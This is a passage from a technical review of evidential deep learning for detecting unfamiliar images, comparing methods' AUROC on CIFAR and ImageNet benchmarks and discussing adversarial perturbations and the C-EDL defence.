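| Posterior Network | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Distilled bootstrap | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

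and then for CIFAR-100:

| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, with unknown samples | 0.748 | 0.731 | 0.616 | 0.729 |
| Belief matching | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.714 | 0.648 |
| Original EDL | 0.687 | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.505 |
| Posterior Network | 0.759 | 0.708 | 0.644 | 0.579 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.684 |

On CIFAR-10, the Prior Network was 0.13 to 0.25 worse than belief matching on every collection. With differential entropy as the score, its CIFAR-10 average rose from 0.760 to 0.798, still far below belief matching's 0.941. On CIFAR-100, the two had the same average, 0.706, and their results varied a lot between runs.

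Shen and colleagues describe the classical evidential methods as comparable, with no clear advantage from either training with unknown samples or using density estimates. On CIFAR-10, the Prior Network performs worse than this description suggests.

The finding that a smaller λ improves detection comes from testing four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. Choosing λ from these results would mean tuning on the unfamiliar test images, but the trend is consistent enough that a small λ is a sensible first choice.

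The networks distilled from 100 ordinary classifiers did best overall. On CIFAR-10, the bootstrap version had an average AUROC of 0.949, barely above belief matching's 0.943. The advantage was larger on CIFAR-100, where the distilled ensemble averaged 0.757. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet rose from 0.766 to 0.832 with differential entropy, so part of its advantage depends on which uncertainty score is used.

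The source of the disagreement also affects detection. A network trained on the disagreement that dropout produces in a single classifier averaged only 0.878 on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 0.316, far below chance. Training more classifiers for the bootstrap improved detection, particularly on CIFAR-100, so the hundredfold increase in training computation is hard to avoid.

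### Why other papers found large gains

Several experiments used CIFAR-10 as the known data, CIFAR-100 as the auxiliary data and TinyImageNet as a test set, so readers can see which result differs from the others.

| Network | AUROC on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|
| Plain network, Malinin and Gales (2018) | 0.887 |
| Plain network, Nandy and colleagues | 0.889 |
| Belief matching, Shen and colleagues | 0.874 |
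| Prior Network, reverse KL, Malinin and Gales (2019) | 0.957 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL, Nandy and colleagues | 0.978 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL, Shen and colleagues | 0.740 |

The three networks trained only on known classes score within 0.015 of each other, so the disagreement is about the Prior Network. It did much better than these networks in two groups' experiments and much worse in the third group's.

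The CIFAR-100 results suggest that the Prior Network failed to learn from its auxiliary samples. TinyImageNet was both the auxiliary data and a test set, so it should have been the easiest of the four tests, but it was the hardest, with an AUROC of 0.616. Poor generalisation would not explain this, because the network would still recognise images from the collection it had trained on.

Shen and colleagues attribute poor detection to the network architecture. They trained Prior Networks with VGG-16 and ResNet backbones and found that detection improved when they removed the batch normalisation layers. They suggest that these layers also explain why other groups failed to reproduce the original Prior Network results.

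Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its average and spread over the current batch of training images, and at test time it uses averages collected during training. They do not explain why this harms Prior Networks, but one possible reason is that known and auxiliary images may pass through the network in separate batches. Each batch is then centred on its own average, which changes or removes some of the differences between the two groups. At test time the network applies the same averages to both, so it receives features unlike those it trained on.

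Batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because outlier exposure worked well for Wang and colleagues with ResNet-18, which normally includes batch normalisation.

Two other set-up details may have contributed. The Prior Network's training and validation losses fluctuated because the known and auxiliary loss terms conflicted, so Shen and colleagues kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. Accuracy depends only on how the network divides its evidence among the classes, so this rule can select a version whose total evidence does not usefully distinguish known from auxiliary images. The backbone also compressed each CIFAR-10 image into six numbers before the final layers. Six numbers may be enough to separate the ten classes from one another but too few to separate them from the varied images in CIFAR-100 as well.

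Neither possibility has been tested directly, but both are easy to check. A researcher could select the version by its AUROC on held-out auxiliary images, without access to the test unknowns, and repeat the experiment with wider features. If the Prior Network still cannot recognise held-out images from its own auxiliary collection, its results on other collections are weak evidence about the value of training with unknown samples.

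From all these results, it seems that unknown samples help a great deal on standard image tests when training succeeds, but that known-class training is much easier to get right. The gain from unknown samples is also larger when the test data resemble the auxiliary data.

### Evidential classifiers beside other detectors

Evidential classifiers using either strategy also need to be compared with ordinary networks. Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and on ImageNet with ResNet-50, averaging over three runs. The table gives AUROC for some of these methods.

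| Method | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Original EDL | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
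| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The original EDL scored below the plain network in all four columns. The difference on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 is about as large as the variation between runs, but the difference on ImageNet is clear. EDL was also worse at ranking its own errors on both datasets. The Posterior Network was close to chance on ImageNet, where it had to estimate a density for each of a thousand classes in a space of only 16 dimensions.

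These results are strong evidence against the 2018 version of evidential learning, but they are less conclusive about later versions. Hofman and colleagues set α = e + 1 and used the squared-error loss, which Pandey and Yu had found weak with only a hundred classes. With a thousand classes, this formula for α means the true class needs evidence of 8,990 to reach an expected probability of 0.9, even when the other classes have none. The benchmark omits R-EDL, which reduces this requirement, and RED, which helps the network learn from examples with little evidence. It also omits methods that train on unknown samples.

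DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) is an ordinary classifier with a Gaussian density for each class in its feature space and a limit on how far each layer can stretch distances. It is much like Density Aware EDL without the evidential loss. On CIFAR-10 it was better than the plain network and the original EDL. On ImageNet it was slightly better than the plain network on far-OOD images but much worse on near-OOD ones. An image of an unfamiliar bird species, for example, may lie in a dense part of feature space and so get a high density score, as an image from a known class would.

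The credal wrapper also shows how much AUROC depends on the choice of score. It uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble and finds the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives each class. Its score is the gap between the smallest and largest entropy that those ranges allow. This raised AUROC by 0.008 to 0.024 without further training. An evidential method that beats an ensemble by 0.01 may therefore do so only because it uses a better score.

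Detectors that need little compute can also be competitive. In Ray's comparison, the softmax network's average AUROC rose from 0.867 to 0.880 when the score was the free energy of the logits, and to 0.897 when it was the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. The evidential network scored 0.858, though its low accuracy makes this a weak comparison.

Ray's own method reached 0.948. Its final stage, which combines three scores, was trained partly on house numbers, but an ablation suggests that this does not explain its success. A version of the method averaged 0.938 when trained with only random noise as unknown samples, and 0.937 with both noise and house numbers. The final stage receives only three scores for each image, so it can learn little about what a house number looks like. However, noise was also one of the tests, and the ablation compares a single run of each version.

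### Inputs altered to look familiar

None of these tests includes an adversary trying to fool the detector. An adversary can slightly change the pixels of an unfamiliar image so that the network produces plenty of evidence for a known class. The changes can be too small to notice because their effects add up across many pixels. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values. Suppose that raising a value by 1 would change a class's logit by 0.1 on average, upwards for some values and downwards for others. Moving every value by 0.01 in the right direction then raises the logit by about 3.1. With an exponential evidence function, the evidence increases about 22-fold.

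Training only on known classes offers little protection because the loss does not involve unfamiliar images. In *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) trained an evidential network on handwritten digits, then altered a picture of clothing to fool it. As they allowed larger alterations, the evidence rose past the level below which the image would be rejected. They argue that later versions of the loss have the same weakness because they also rely on a single pass through the network, which leaves no way to correct a confident mistake.

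Their remedy is conflict-aware EDL (C-EDL), which works on a network that is already trained. It makes several versions of each input with small transformations that should not change the label, and computes the concentration parameters for each. It then measures how much the parameters vary:

$$C_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\alpha_k$ across the versions. If a class has parameters of 19, 20 and 21, its ratio is 0.04. If it has 5, 15 and 40, the mean is the same but the ratio is 0.74. A second measure rises when two classes both have strong evidence in the same version. The more conflict there is, the more C-EDL reduces the evidence. An adversarial change is often finely adjusted to the exact pixels, so a small shift can disrupt it and make the evidence collapse.

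The largest reductions that Barker and colleagues report for C-EDL across their tests are about 55% in the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted and about 90% in the share of attacked inputs accepted. They report no change in accuracy on known inputs. To make each prediction, C-EDL runs the model once on each version of the input.

Strong evidence for two classes, called dissonance, is the right output for a smudged digit. The second measure reduces this evidence, which turns dissonance into vacuity, so the user can no longer tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Using only the first measure would avoid this for inputs that are consistently ambiguous.

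The main support for the unknown-sample strategy is a 2019 experiment in which Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network to give adversarial images low evidence. This training halved the success rate of attacks on CIFAR-10, including attacks designed to leave the uncertainty unchanged. But those attacks started from known images and tried to change their labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily someone could make an unfamiliar image look familiar.

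Ordinary auxiliary samples are unlikely to prevent that. They teach the network to separate known images from auxiliary ones, and an adversary can attack this distinction like any other classification. A more direct defence would be to alter each auxiliary image during training to raise its evidence as much as possible, then penalise the evidence on the altered image. This would add several passes to each training step and protect only against changes of the kind and size used in training.

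C-EDL needs only the concentration parameters, so one could also apply it to a Prior Network. With either strategy, an adversary who knows the transformations can look for a change that raises the evidence in all the transformed versions at once. This is harder than fooling a single pass, but the same gradient methods apply.
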